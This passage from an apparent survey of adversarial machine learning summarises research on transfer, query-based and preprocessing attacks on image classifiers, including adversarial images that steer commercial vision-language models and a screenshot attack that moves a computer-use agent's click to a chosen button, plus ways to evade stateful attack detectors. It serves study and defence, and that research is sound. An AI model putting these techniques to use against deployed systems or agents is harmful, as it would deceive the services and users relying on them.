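To test these ideas, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s in 784-pixel images. They used 5,900 images to train each target and a separate 5,900 to train each surrogate. The attacker never queried the target, even to label her own data. They used six learning algorithms, including neural networks, logistic classifiers and random forests, and trained a simpler and a more complex version of each. They attacked 1,000 test images and repeated the experiment ten times, dividing the data differently each time.

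For each pair of models, they measured the cosine between the gradients and compared the change built on the surrogate with the change an attacker with full knowledge would have built on the target. Pairs with higher cosines produced more similar changes, and the correlation was statistically significant by both measures they used. As the formula predicts, pairs with higher cosines also had a higher ratio of transfer errors to full-knowledge errors, and this correlation was also significant.

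Attacks built on the simpler surrogates caused more errors on average than attacks built on complex ones trained with the same algorithm. They were about as effective when the attacker had only a fifth of the surrogate data, or 1,180 images. So for this task, a small collection of similar images was a good substitute for knowing the model.

The random forests show how a transfer attack can work even when the target has no usable gradient. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which compares pixel values with fixed thresholds. One tree labelled an image as an 8 if a certain pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.002. An attack built on another model raised this pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's answer to 8. The attack slightly altered almost every pixel, so it was likely to cross a threshold like this in most trees.

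When Demontis and colleagues repeated the tests on Android malware, the main results held, but the random forests were much more robust. In these tests the attacker could only add features to a program, at most 30 out of 5,000, which was rarely enough to affect all the trees.

These experiments favoured the attacker because the surrogate's data came from the same collection as the target's and because, with only two labels, every error was the one she wanted. Although the cosine explains which attacks transfer, an attacker can't compute it for her own surrogate without the target's gradient. At best, she can estimate that gradient by querying the target.

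### Different data, class balance and architecture

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tested attackers whose guesses about the target's training were wrong. They trained 72 classifiers to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. For each task, they collected one set of images through Google and another through Bing. They also varied the class balance, from equal numbers of both classes to four times as many of one, and the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers), using AlexNet, ResNet and VGG. They then used each classifier as both surrogate and target in tests of seven computed attacks.

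Architecture mattered most. Attacks worked better when the surrogate and target shared an architecture, even if the data source or class balance differed. When the architectures differed, attacks were often almost useless, even though Alecci and colleagues allowed changes of up to 30% of the pixel range, about 19 times the 4/255 that many other studies use.

One computed attack, TI-FGSM, stood out. It was the only one of the seven designed for transfer, and the changes it makes to a picture are meant to keep working when the picture shifts slightly. For men and women, its success rate was close to 100% in four of the eight combinations of matching and mismatched conditions.

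Alecci and colleagues also tried six simple alterations that require no knowledge of any model, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square. These beat the computed attacks in about a quarter of the comparisons for the first two tasks and 30% for the third, mostly when the architectures differed. An attack computed on a different architecture from the target's can therefore do worse than a crude alteration, although a black square over a face is easy to notice.

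The effect of class balance depended on which error the attacker wanted to cause. When the target's training data had four women for every man, TI-FGSM reliably made the target label men as women, whatever the balance of the surrogate's data. The opposite error was extremely hard to cause, probably because a classifier trained on such data tends to choose the more common label when neither clearly fits. This tendency would help many real attackers, who want malware or hate speech to be classified as harmless files or messages, which are more common.

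The evidence on data sources is less clear. For the most unbalanced training sets, Alecci and colleagues tested surrogates trained on Bing images against targets trained on Google images, and the reverse. The Google-trained targets were easier to fool on images of men and women, but the direction made very little difference for cats and dogs. Because the surrogate and target used different sources in both cases, this comparison cannot show how much a matching source would have helped.

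Attacks also transferred better when the classification task was harder. They transferred worst for bicycles and motorbikes, which the classifiers distinguished almost perfectly, and best for men and women, which the classifiers confused most often even without an attack.

Alecci and colleagues conclude that simple surrogates are not always best, which seems to contradict Demontis and colleagues. Both results could be true, because Alecci and colleagues judge simplicity by counting the parameters of different architectures, while Demontis and colleagues compare only models trained with the same algorithm.

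### Defended and undefended surrogates

Knowing whether a target has a defence can matter as much as knowing its architecture. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine transfer attacks using 181 models, about half of them defended. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers built to resist attack. The table shows the average rise in error rate, in percentage points, on two standard image sets, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in 10 classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

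| Target | Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 71.4 | 33.3 |
| Undefended | Defended | 19.3 | 7.1 |
| Defended | Undefended | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Defended | Defended | 8.1 | 4.0 |

Defended surrogates were up to 3.2 times as effective as undefended ones against defended targets, but up to 4.7 times less effective against undefended targets. The attacker does best when her surrogate and the target are both undefended or both defended, even if their defences differ.

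The averages include some weak attacks. In a longer version of the paper, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) report that VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest attacks, raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 targets by 3.4 points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.2 points with a defended one. They found no consistent link between how robust a defended surrogate was and how well its attacks transferred to other defended models. An attacker who knows only that the target has some defence can therefore use almost any defended model as a surrogate.

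One attack, LGV, did well against undefended CIFAR-10 targets even with most defended surrogates. It trains the surrogate further before attacking, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this removes much of the surrogate's defence.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found the same pattern on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255. Replacing an undefended surrogate with a defended one lowered success against an undefended network by 35 percentage points on average, but raised it by about 6 points against defended targets. The results for Swin-L, one of the most robust classifiers tested, show how much each kind of knowledge helped the attacker.

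| Attacker's knowledge of Swin-L | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None; undefended surrogate | GHOST | 0.5% |
| That it is defended; defended surrogate | GHOST | 8.2% |
| Everything | AutoAttack | 26% |

GHOST is a transfer attack that slightly varies its surrogate during the attack. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, so some of its advantage probably comes from better methods rather than better knowledge. Even so, the differences are far larger than for undefended targets. Against an undefended ResNet-50, LGV succeeded 90% of the time with an ordinary surrogate, so full knowledge could have added at most 10 points. Against a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, LGV succeeded only 3% of the time, while AutoAttack with full knowledge reached 44%.

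In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) argue more broadly that adversarial training makes models better surrogates in general, so a developer who publishes a robust model may endanger other developers' models. They adversarially trained models of 36 architectures and compared them with publicly available, ordinarily trained models of the same architectures. From these they tested eight surrogates against sixteen targets on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. Attacks made with adversarially trained surrogates reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained targets to 13%, compared with 48% for attacks made with ordinarily trained surrogates. For ordinarily trained targets, the figures were 27% and 33%.

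The three studies' findings match for defended targets and differ only for undefended ones, most likely because of the size of the changes. Awad and colleagues trained their defended models to resist changes of 2/255 but attacked with changes eight times as large, 16/255. The Fenaux and Djilani teams attacked ImageNet models with changes of 4/255, the budget that RobustBench uses to rank its defences.

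The surrogates of Awad and colleagues were also only mildly robust. Their adversarially trained DenseNet-121, for example, labelled 64% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 13% after a full-knowledge PGD attack at 4/255. The nine defended models that Djilani and colleagues tested kept 25% to 60% accuracy at the same budget against the stronger AutoAttack. Djilani and colleagues distinguish "mildly" from "extremely" robust surrogates when they compare their results with earlier work in which lightly trained surrogates had done well.

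Differences in what the models learn could explain why the budget matters. Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced two versions of a network. The defended version relied on the head, body and legs of an ostrich, while the undefended one relied on feather textures and patches of background. A change of 16/255 may be large enough to disturb the outlines that all classifiers use to some extent. A change of 4/255 may disturb little except fine texture. A defended surrogate's gradient contains little information about fine texture, so the cosine in the formula between that gradient and an undefended target's would be low.

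This explanation is untested. The studies used different attacks as well as different budgets, and none varied the training budget and the attack budget separately. The surrogate's degree of robustness alone doesn't seem to explain the results. Fenaux and colleagues used three defended surrogates on each set of images, and the least robust of the three was on average the least effective against undefended targets.

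### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

Most of these targets were classifiers that the researchers could download, unlike commercial vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. Because the answer is text, an attacker can aim for many different wrong answers. In the usual test, she picks a second picture and alters the first so that the model describes it as if it were the second. She uses open image models as surrogates and follows their gradients to make their internal representation of the altered picture resemble that of the second.

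Attacks of this kind now work on recent commercial models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports targeted success rates of 69% on version 4.6 of Anthropic's Claude and 77% on version 4.7, so the newer version was no more resistant. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reports an average of 67% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 pairs of pictures for each. The attacker may not need a separate calculation for each picture, since *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single change that can be added to different pictures to steer commercial models towards a chosen answer.

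Success depends heavily on the attack method, even when the attacker knows no more about the target. In the October tests, the best earlier attack averaged a 45% success rate on the same five models. The new attack raised the rate from 25% to 56% on GPT-5.6 Luna, but by only 7 points on Claude Opus 5. A low success rate with one method is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from transfer attacks.

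Many transferred attacks still fail. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) finds that simple transfer attacks work less well on commercial models than on open ones, which it attributes to a larger gap between surrogate and target. It therefore tests commercial models only with a stronger version, which uses several surrogates and randomly varies the picture while computing the attack. This variation also helps an attacker who doesn't know how the target resizes its input.

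The formula suggests why several surrogates help. If each surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's gradient, and the remaining parts are unrelated to each other, averaging four gradients raises the cosine to about 0.53, because the shared part remains while the unrelated parts partly cancel. Averaging ten would raise it to about 0.7. Real surrogates gain less because models trained on similar data share some of their errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

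Attackers also cause errors much more often than the specific errors they want. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that, in tests on Claude 3.5, its method made the model misdescribe the picture 67% of the time but give the intended description only 26% of the time. For an earlier method, M-Attack, the figures were 52% and 7%. M-Attack comes from a 2025 paper whose title claims a success rate of over 90% against three OpenAI models. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since the answers are free text and each team has to decide how close a description must be to count as a success.

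A targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong label, needs a surrogate that represents that label in much the same way as the target does. An untargeted attack is easier because the attacker only has to move the picture away from what the target recognizes, which she can do in many directions. The three studies of defended surrogates counted any wrong label as a success, so their figures apply only to untargeted attacks.

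## Learning about the target by querying it

Every answer to a query depends on the target itself, unlike a surrogate's gradient. But queries cost money, take time, and leave a record. The number of queries an attacker needs depends mainly on whether the target returns scores or only a label.

### When the target returns scores

Many image services return a confidence score with each label. Suppose the score for the correct label falls from 0.700 to 0.698 when the attacker brightens one pixel. She now knows that brightening this pixel helps her, and she can estimate how much from the size of the drop. But estimating the full gradient this way for a picture with 150,528 values would take at least that many queries, and she needs a new estimate after each step.

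Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead used random patterns that change every pixel at once. If F(x) is the score for the label the attacker wants, she adds a small multiple σ of a pattern u to the picture, then subtracts it, and compares the two scores. The average over n patterns, each weighted by the difference it made, approximates the gradient:

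∇F ≈ (1/2nσ) Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

She then uses this estimate in projected gradient descent. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the attack made the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label 99.2% of the time, without changing any pixel by more than 5% of its range. It took a median of 11,550 queries, which Ilyas and colleagues estimate is 100 to 1,000 times fewer than earlier methods of estimating the gradient needed.

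An attack can also use scores without estimating a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) recolours a randomly placed square and keeps the change if it reduces the correct label's lead over the others. With the same 5% limit, it fooled three ImageNet classifiers on at least 99.7% of pictures, using an average of 31 to 197 queries. These attacks were untargeted, so the query counts aren't comparable with the 11,550 above.

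The squares help because many image networks process small patches of neighbouring pixels. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed scattered pixels independently, the average number of queries for one classifier rose from 73 to 401. An attacker who knows nothing about the target beyond this general fact about image networks can therefore use about 80% fewer queries.

The Square Attack can beat attacks that use the target's gradient. On one classifier of handwritten digits with misleading gradients, accuracy fell to 2.4% under the Square Attack, compared with 36% under PGD with 100 random starting points. An attacker with full knowledge of the target can also run the Square Attack, so this result doesn't make knowing less an advantage.

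### When the target returns only a label

An attacker who sees only the target's label for a picture learns almost nothing from most small changes, because the label stays the same. Small changes are informative only near the decision boundary, where the label changes. Label-only attacks therefore usually start with a picture that already has the wrong label and move it towards the original.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, found deceptive inputs by querying the classifier in a random walk called the Boundary Attack. To make a classifier label a cat as a Dalmatian, they started with a photograph of a Dalmatian. At each step they changed it randomly without changing its distance from the cat picture, then moved it slightly closer to the cat. If the label was still "Dalmatian", they kept the result, and otherwise they tried another random change.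 After about 10,000 queries, people could clearly see a cat in the picture, but the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian.

In untargeted tests on a ResNet-50, the walk took an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, but its final changes to the input were about as small as those made by attacks with full knowledge of the model. It also fooled two commercial models from Clarifai, though these were harder to attack and sometimes required visible noise.

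The Boundary Attack learns little from steps that fail. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. They first find a point x close to the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between a correctly labelled picture and a mislabelled one. They then query B points around x and compute

(1/B) Σ φ(x + αu_b) u_b.

Each u_b is a random vector of length 1, and α is a small distance. φ is +1 if the target mislabels that point and −1 if it labels it correctly. The average keeps the directions that cause an error and reverses the others, so it points roughly along the gradient, straight across the boundary into the region of wrong labels.

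In an example with a two-pixel picture, the attacker doesn't know that the gradient is (0.8, −0.2). She starts on the boundary and tries four directions.

| Direction u | Label | φ | φu |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Wrong | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | Correct | −1 | (0, −1) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | Correct | −1 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Wrong | +1 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The last column adds up to (2.2, −1), and dividing by four gives (0.55, −0.25), which is about 10 degrees from the true gradient (a cosine of 0.98). She moves in this direction, then back towards the original picture until she reaches the boundary again, usually closer to the original than before. Then she repeats these steps.

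If the distance α is too large, the curve of the boundary distorts the estimate. If it is too small, all the test points may lie on the same side of the boundary, because her search never lands exactly on it, and she then learns nothing from the answers.

The next table compares the two attacks on an ImageNet classifier. It converts the median distances that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report into a typical change per colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

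| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 6.4 | 58 | 47 |
| 5,000 | 21 | 1.5 | 54 | 25 |
| 20,000 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 27 | 7.2 |

Four directions were enough for two pixels, but a real picture needs far more. If the boundary is nearly flat around x, 100 random directions in 150,528 dimensions give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.02. That is ten times better than a random guess, but far below the surrogate's 0.3 in the earlier example. To match that surrogate at a single point, the attacker would need about 23,000 labels, or exact scores for about 15,000 directions, so a label near the boundary is roughly two-thirds as useful as a score. Label-only attacks take many queries largely because the attacker has to reach the boundary and stay close to it.

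An attacker can save queries by considering fewer kinds of change. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) notes that label-only attacks should search as few dimensions as possible. The driver in the car park, who gets only the plate number on her receipt, could consider only ten possible marks on the plate. If she already had a plate the program was on the verge of misreading, 50 visits would give her a cosine of almost 0.9.

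Newer attacks also get more information from each label. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions at the same distance from the original input. If only one changes the label, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to locate the boundary exactly in either direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a success rate over 6 percentage points higher than that of an earlier label-only attack against an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier.

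### Training a surrogate on the answers

An attacker can also send the target many pictures, record its answers and train a surrogate model to reproduce them, which is called model extraction. She can then use the surrogate's gradient to craft deceptive pictures without sending the target any more queries.

This works best when the task is simple. Brendel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it worked well for handwritten digits, where examples of a class look alike, but that nobody had yet shown that it worked on more varied photographs. According to Ilyas and colleagues, earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, including those that used extracted surrogates, needed on the order of millions of queries.

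An attacker only has to extract the model once, but a direct attack needs new queries for every picture. Suppose extraction takes E queries, a fraction s of the attacks built on the surrogate succeed, and a direct attack takes q queries per success. Extraction then takes fewer queries overall if she attacks more than E/(sq) pictures. With a million queries for extraction and a 50% transfer rate, that threshold is about 170 pictures if a direct attack takes 11,550 queries, and more than 27,000 if it takes only 73. Extraction therefore suits someone who wants to send thousands of disguised pictures past a filter and doesn't mind if some fail, but not someone who needs one particular picture to succeed.

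Many attackers would do better to combine queries with a surrogate, as Suya and colleagues did when they started the Square Attack from surrogate examples. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that such starting points help whether the target returns scores or labels. *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studied attackers limited to fewer than ten queries. Under this limit and without a surrogate, the Square Attack fooled one ImageNet classifier 38% of the time, while two other query attacks succeeded less than 6% of the time. Yang and colleagues used the target's scores to adjust the surrogate's loss so that it weighted the possible labels as the target did. This raised the success rate by up to 31 percentage points over four earlier attacks that also combined queries with a surrogate.

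An attacker can also use queries to learn about the observation channel. Sitawarin and colleagues could often identify common preprocessing steps with a few hundred queries.

### Restricting the answers

Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on the same classifier, varying which of three kinds of answer it returned to queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, reports that Google's Cloud Vision service charges $1.50 per 1,000 queries and allows 1,800 queries a minute. The last two columns below apply those figures to the attacks.

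| What the target returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $17 | 6 minutes |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $74 | 28 minutes |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $4,050 | 25 hours |

Hiding all but the top score roughly quadrupled the number of queries the attack needed, while hiding every score multiplied it by more than 200. Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing scores by querying many noisy copies of each picture and counting how often the label the attacker wanted came back, which accounts for part of the second increase. Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries, but the comparison by Suya and colleagues showed that hiding scores still helps the defender.

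An operator could also round the scores. If a service rounds to the nearest 1% and a small test change shifts the score by 0.01%, the attacker usually sees no difference. She can make larger test changes, but her gradient estimate will be less accurate. She can also look for a picture whose rounded score is about to switch, say from 62% to 63%. The rounded score then behaves like a label at a decision boundary, so the HopSkipJump estimate works there too. These switching points are common, and she can find one without starting from a picture that already has the wrong label. Rounding the scores should therefore protect the target less than hiding them.

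Strict rate limits slow attackers who need many queries but do little against one who needs only ten. At 1,000 queries a day, the attack with full scores would take 12 days and the label-only attack more than seven years. But the limits usually apply to each account, so someone with 100 accounts could work 100 times as fast. They also inconvenience honest customers with many pictures to process.

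### Detecting suspicious sequences

Query attacks usually send long runs of very similar pictures, which most ordinary users have no reason to do. In stateful detection, the operator keeps a history of queries and looks for such runs.

The detector built by Chen, Carlini and Wagner uses a neural network to turn each query into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for pictures that look alike, and stores the lists from each user's recent queries. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar ones in the user's history and raises an alarm if their average distance from the new one is below a threshold. The operator then closes the account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would cause an alarm.

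The detector was tested against the Boundary Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels. The attack always succeeded eventually, but it took an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms. That is about one alarm every 51 queries, the fastest possible rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. If each alarm closed an account, the attacker would need nearly 300 accounts to produce one deceptive picture.

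Chen, Carlini and Wagner then tried to evade their own detector by disguising the queries. The attacker alters each picture before sending it, for example by changing its brightness, to make successive queries look less alike while keeping the answers useful. The most effective disguise came from a neural network trained for the purpose. Attacks using it succeeded 76% of the time but still set off 97 alarms on average, compared with the 12 that a detector comparing raw pixels would have raised. They also trained a surrogate on widely spaced queries around a single picture. That attack set off 82 alarms and succeeded only 14% of the time.

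An attacker with a single account could avoid alarms by sending unrelated pictures until her earlier queries drop out of the history. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimate that if the history holds 10,000 queries, this would raise the cost of one deceptive picture from about $20 to $1,500. That would deter a prankster but not someone who expects to make more than $1,500 from the deception.

A detector that checks each user separately also misses an attacker who spreads her queries over many accounts. Blacklight, a later system, compares digital fingerprints of each query with those of everyone's past queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) notes that both systems may flag harmless pictures that happen to be similar, such as stills from a security camera. The car park has this problem because its camera photographs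 the same barrier all day. Even with varied pictures, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about ten alarms for an honest customer who sends 10,000 pictures. Chen, Carlini and Wagner accept that a real service may need a lower rate.

Attackers have also found ways to evade Blacklight. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) reported tests in which Blacklight caught one competing attack 95% of the time and the others every time. But it failed against a version of the paper's own attack that randomly varied its queries so that their fingerprints no longer matched.

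Some newer detectors look at the target's answers as well as the queries. One flags runs of queries whose two highest scores are nearly equal, a sign that someone is exploring the decision boundary. Other recent defences, including *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), specifically counter attackers who receive scores.

These attackers are hard to catch because they may need few queries. A detector that compares each query with 50 earlier ones can't raise an alarm before the 51st, but the Square Attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 with a median of 11 queries. An attack that combines a surrogate with fewer than ten queries would also escape this detector, and an attack built entirely on a surrogate sends the target only the finished picture.

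## What reaches the observer: preprocessing and sensors

Software may crop, shrink and compress a deceptive picture before it reaches the classifier. These changes can make the attack fail even if the attacker knows every parameter of the classifier.

### Different pictures, identical inputs

Preprocessing discards information, so it turns many different pictures into the same one. If the software crops a picture of 256 × 256 pixels to the central 224 × 224, it removes a border containing 23% of the pixels, and nothing an attacker draws there can affect the label. Shrinking usually discards much more. Nearest-neighbour resizing, the simplest method, copies pixels at regular intervals and ignores the others, so shrinking a photograph from 1,024 pixels a side to 224 keeps about one pixel in 21. Bilinear and bicubic resizing take a weighted average of a few neighbouring pixels, so if the attacker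 brightens one pixel and darkens the next, the two changes may cancel.

Compression discards detail by rounding. The simplest case is quantization, which limits each pixel to a few allowed values. With 4 bits per pixel, the 16 allowed values are spaced 17 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Pixels of 103 and 109 both become 102, so raising a pixel from 103 to 109 has no effect. But 110 becomes 102 while 111 becomes 119, so an attacker who knows where the thresholds are can turn a change of 1 into a change of 17. JPEG compression instead rounds the strengths of wave patterns within small blocks of the picture.

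Preprocessing can remove part of the change that an attacker who relies on queries makes to a picture. It can also make two different test pictures identical before they reach the classifier, so she learns nothing new from some of her queries.

### What ignoring the channel costs

Sitawarin and colleagues measured this loss on an ImageNet classifier that takes pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. They gave each attack 5,000 queries per picture and recorded the distortion, the Euclidean length of the change to the original picture, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table shows the average distortion that HopSkipJump, the label-only attack from the previous section, needed to cause any wrong label.

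| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resize, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic resize, 1,024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resize, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Simple arithmetic explains the nearest-neighbour result. The ignorant attacker spreads her change evenly over the large picture, but only one pixel in 21 survives. The length of such a change grows with the square root of the number of pixels it covers, so she should need √21, or about 4.6, times the distortion. That gives 3.6 × 4.6 ≈ 16.5, which matches the value Sitawarin and colleagues measured. For a picture of 512 pixels a side, the same calculation gives 8.2, and they measured 8.1.

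This penalty depends on how the budget is defined. In both cases the attacker changes a typical colour value by about 2.4 steps out of 255, but the ignorant attacker does so across the whole picture. If the budget limited each pixel separately, there would be almost no penalty for ignoring a nearest-neighbour resize. Ignoring a bilinear resize would still put her at a disadvantage, because averaging weakens her changes and she has to make each one larger to compensate.

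The JPEG result is more surprising. Compression protects the classifier from an attacker who doesn't know about it, but can make the classifier easier to fool for one who does. An attacker who accounts for the compression needs a distortion of only 1.5, less than half of what she needs with no preprocessing. This is probably because rounding can enlarge a well-placed change, as in the quantization example. Compression also damages the picture, which may leave it closer to a wrong label before the attack begins.

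An attacker who doesn't know about a resize can't make up for it with more queries or a better attack. In tests with another label-only attack, the distortion stopped falling after about 10,000 queries, and the version that ignored the resize never caught up with the one that accounted for it. Sitawarin and colleagues compared several untargeted attacks under nearest-neighbour resizing. The weakest needed a distortion of 5.8 when it accounted for the resize, while the strongest needed 16.5 when it did not. They conclude that getting the preprocessing right matters more than using a stronger attack. This does not hold for cropping, where the strongest attack needed less distortion without knowledge of the crop (4.2) than the weakest did with full information (5.8).

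All these figures come from attacks with carefully chosen settings. With HopSkipJump's default settings, the ignorant attacker needed a distortion of 28.5 under nearest-neighbour resizing, compared with 3.8 for the informed attacker. Knowing the preprocessing also helps an attacker choose good settings.

### Working backwards through a resize

To account for a resize, the attacker shrinks the picture before sending it. The target's software then does not shrink it again, so she can attack the classifier as if there were no preprocessing. Once she has a small deceptive picture, she looks for the large picture that shrinks to it and differs least from her original large picture.

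Resizing is a linear operation, so she can calculate the answer directly. If M is the matrix that shrinks the picture and d is the change she wants in the small picture, the smallest sufficient change to the large one is

δ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹d.

Suppose one pixel of the small picture is the average of four pixels in the large one, so that M = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). To raise the small pixel by 0.1 using the formula, the attacker raises all four large pixels by 0.1, a change of length 0.2. Under nearest-neighbour resizing, she would raise only the copied pixel, a change of length 0.1. This is why the informed attacker in the table needs more distortion for bilinear resizing than for nearest-neighbour.

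Rounding has no such formula, so for quantization and JPEG, Sitawarin and colleagues apply the preprocessing to each test picture before sending it. This way, the attack tries only changes that survive it. They then use a smooth approximation of the rounding to trace the estimated gradient back to the original picture.

An attacker's knowledge helps less when the channel is complicated. Accounting for the compression lowered the distortion only from 25.1 to 15.8 when the compressor was a neural network. In a targeted attack on a chain of resizing, cropping and JPEG compression, accounting for these steps lowered the distortion from 283 to 154.

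### A full-knowledge attack that compression defeats

Compression can also defeat an attacker who has the target's gradient. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked OS-Atlas and UGround, two models that help software agents operate a computer. Each model takes a screenshot and an instruction and writes out the coordinates where the agent should click. The attacker changes each colour value in the screenshot by at most 16/255, trying to move the click, for instance from a quantity field to the checkout button.

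Ran and Zhao knew everything about both models, including how software turns their output into a click. The models write coordinates digit by digit, and an error in the hundreds digit moves the click 100 times as far as the same error in the last digit. Ran and Zhao therefore gave the early digits more weight in the targeted attack, which raised its success rate on UGround from 51% to 63%. They then compressed the finished screenshots with JPEG at quality 75, a step they had left out when computing the attack.

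| Conditions | OS-Atlas, any wrong click | OS-Atlas, chosen click | UGround, any wrong click | UGround, chosen click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge, no compression | 75% | 45% | 73% | 63% |
| Full knowledge, unexpected JPEG | 20% | 4.6% | 17% | 3.8% |
| Attack built on the other model, no compression | 39% | 8.7% | 17% | 3.4% |

When the attacker was trying to cause a specific click, overlooking one compression step reduced the attack's success about as much as lacking access to the target model. A slight blur had a similar effect. Some of the remaining successes in untargeted attacks may not be due to the attack, because compression alone lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on unaltered screenshots from 84% to 79%.

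These attacks were static, so the low figures don't show that compression protects such models. Ran and Zhao did not test an attack computed with the compression included. The JPEG results of Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that such an attack would recover at least part of the loss.

### Identifying the channel by guess and check

An attacker who doesn't know the preprocessing can often find it out. Sitawarin and colleagues' method starts with two pictures that differ by one step out of 255 in a single pixel but get different labels. To build this pair, the attacker takes any two pictures with different labels and repeatedly mixes them, each time keeping a pair whose labels still differ. This takes about 40 queries. The final pair is so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change is likely to push both pictures to the same side.

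She then guesses a preprocessor, such as a bilinear resize to 224 pixels. For each picture in the pair, she makes a heavily altered copy that the guessed preprocessor would turn into exactly the same output as the original. If her guess is right, the classifier receives the same two inputs as before and must return the same two labels. If she is wrong, some of the alterations reach the classifier and at least one label will probably change. She repeats the test with new copies until a wrong guess would have less than a 1% chance of passing, then accepts the guess or moves on to the next.

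Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on image classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, where they could check the answers against the published settings.

| What the attacker has to find | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| One of several common resizes | 49 |
| Any central crop | 52 |
| Any JPEG quality from 50 to 100 | 70 |
| Any resize to between 200 and 800 pixels | 632 |

Crops are quick to find because a guess that is too large never changes the labels, so the attacker can halve the range with each guess. The figure for arbitrary resizes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 543. Even so, 632 queries is about an eighth of the number the attack itself uses on one picture, and the attacker needs to identify the channel only once. At the previous section's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, this would cost about 95 cents.

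The method works only if the true preprocessor is on the attacker's list of guesses. It also requires exact control over the file that the target receives. The driver in the car park has no such control, because ordinary camera noise makes two photographs of the same plate differ by far more than the single step that separates the method's two inputs.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

An attacker can use the pixels that a resize ignores as camouflage. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker writes a second picture into the few pixels that the resize keeps. Someone who looks at the full-size file sees mostly untouched pixels, which might show a cat, while the classifier receives a picture of a dog.

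*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traces the weakness to the way resizing moves a small window of weights across the picture. In its example, bilinear resizing shrinks a row of nine pixels to two. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old ones, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six old pixels have no influence, so an attacker who controls the third, fourth and seventh controls the whole result.

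If S is the innocent picture and T the picture she wants the classifier to receive, she looks for the smallest change Δ for which

scale(S + Δ) ≈ T,

with every pixel staying in its permitted range. She has to know the resizing method and the size of the output, but nothing about the classifier. She can also choose T freely, which makes a targeted error as easy as an untargeted one. Making the classifier more robust does not help, because it labels the picture it receives correctly. The researchers behind *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) caused obvious misclassifications in commercial image services from Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent and Aliyun, even though these services did not reveal how they resized pictures.

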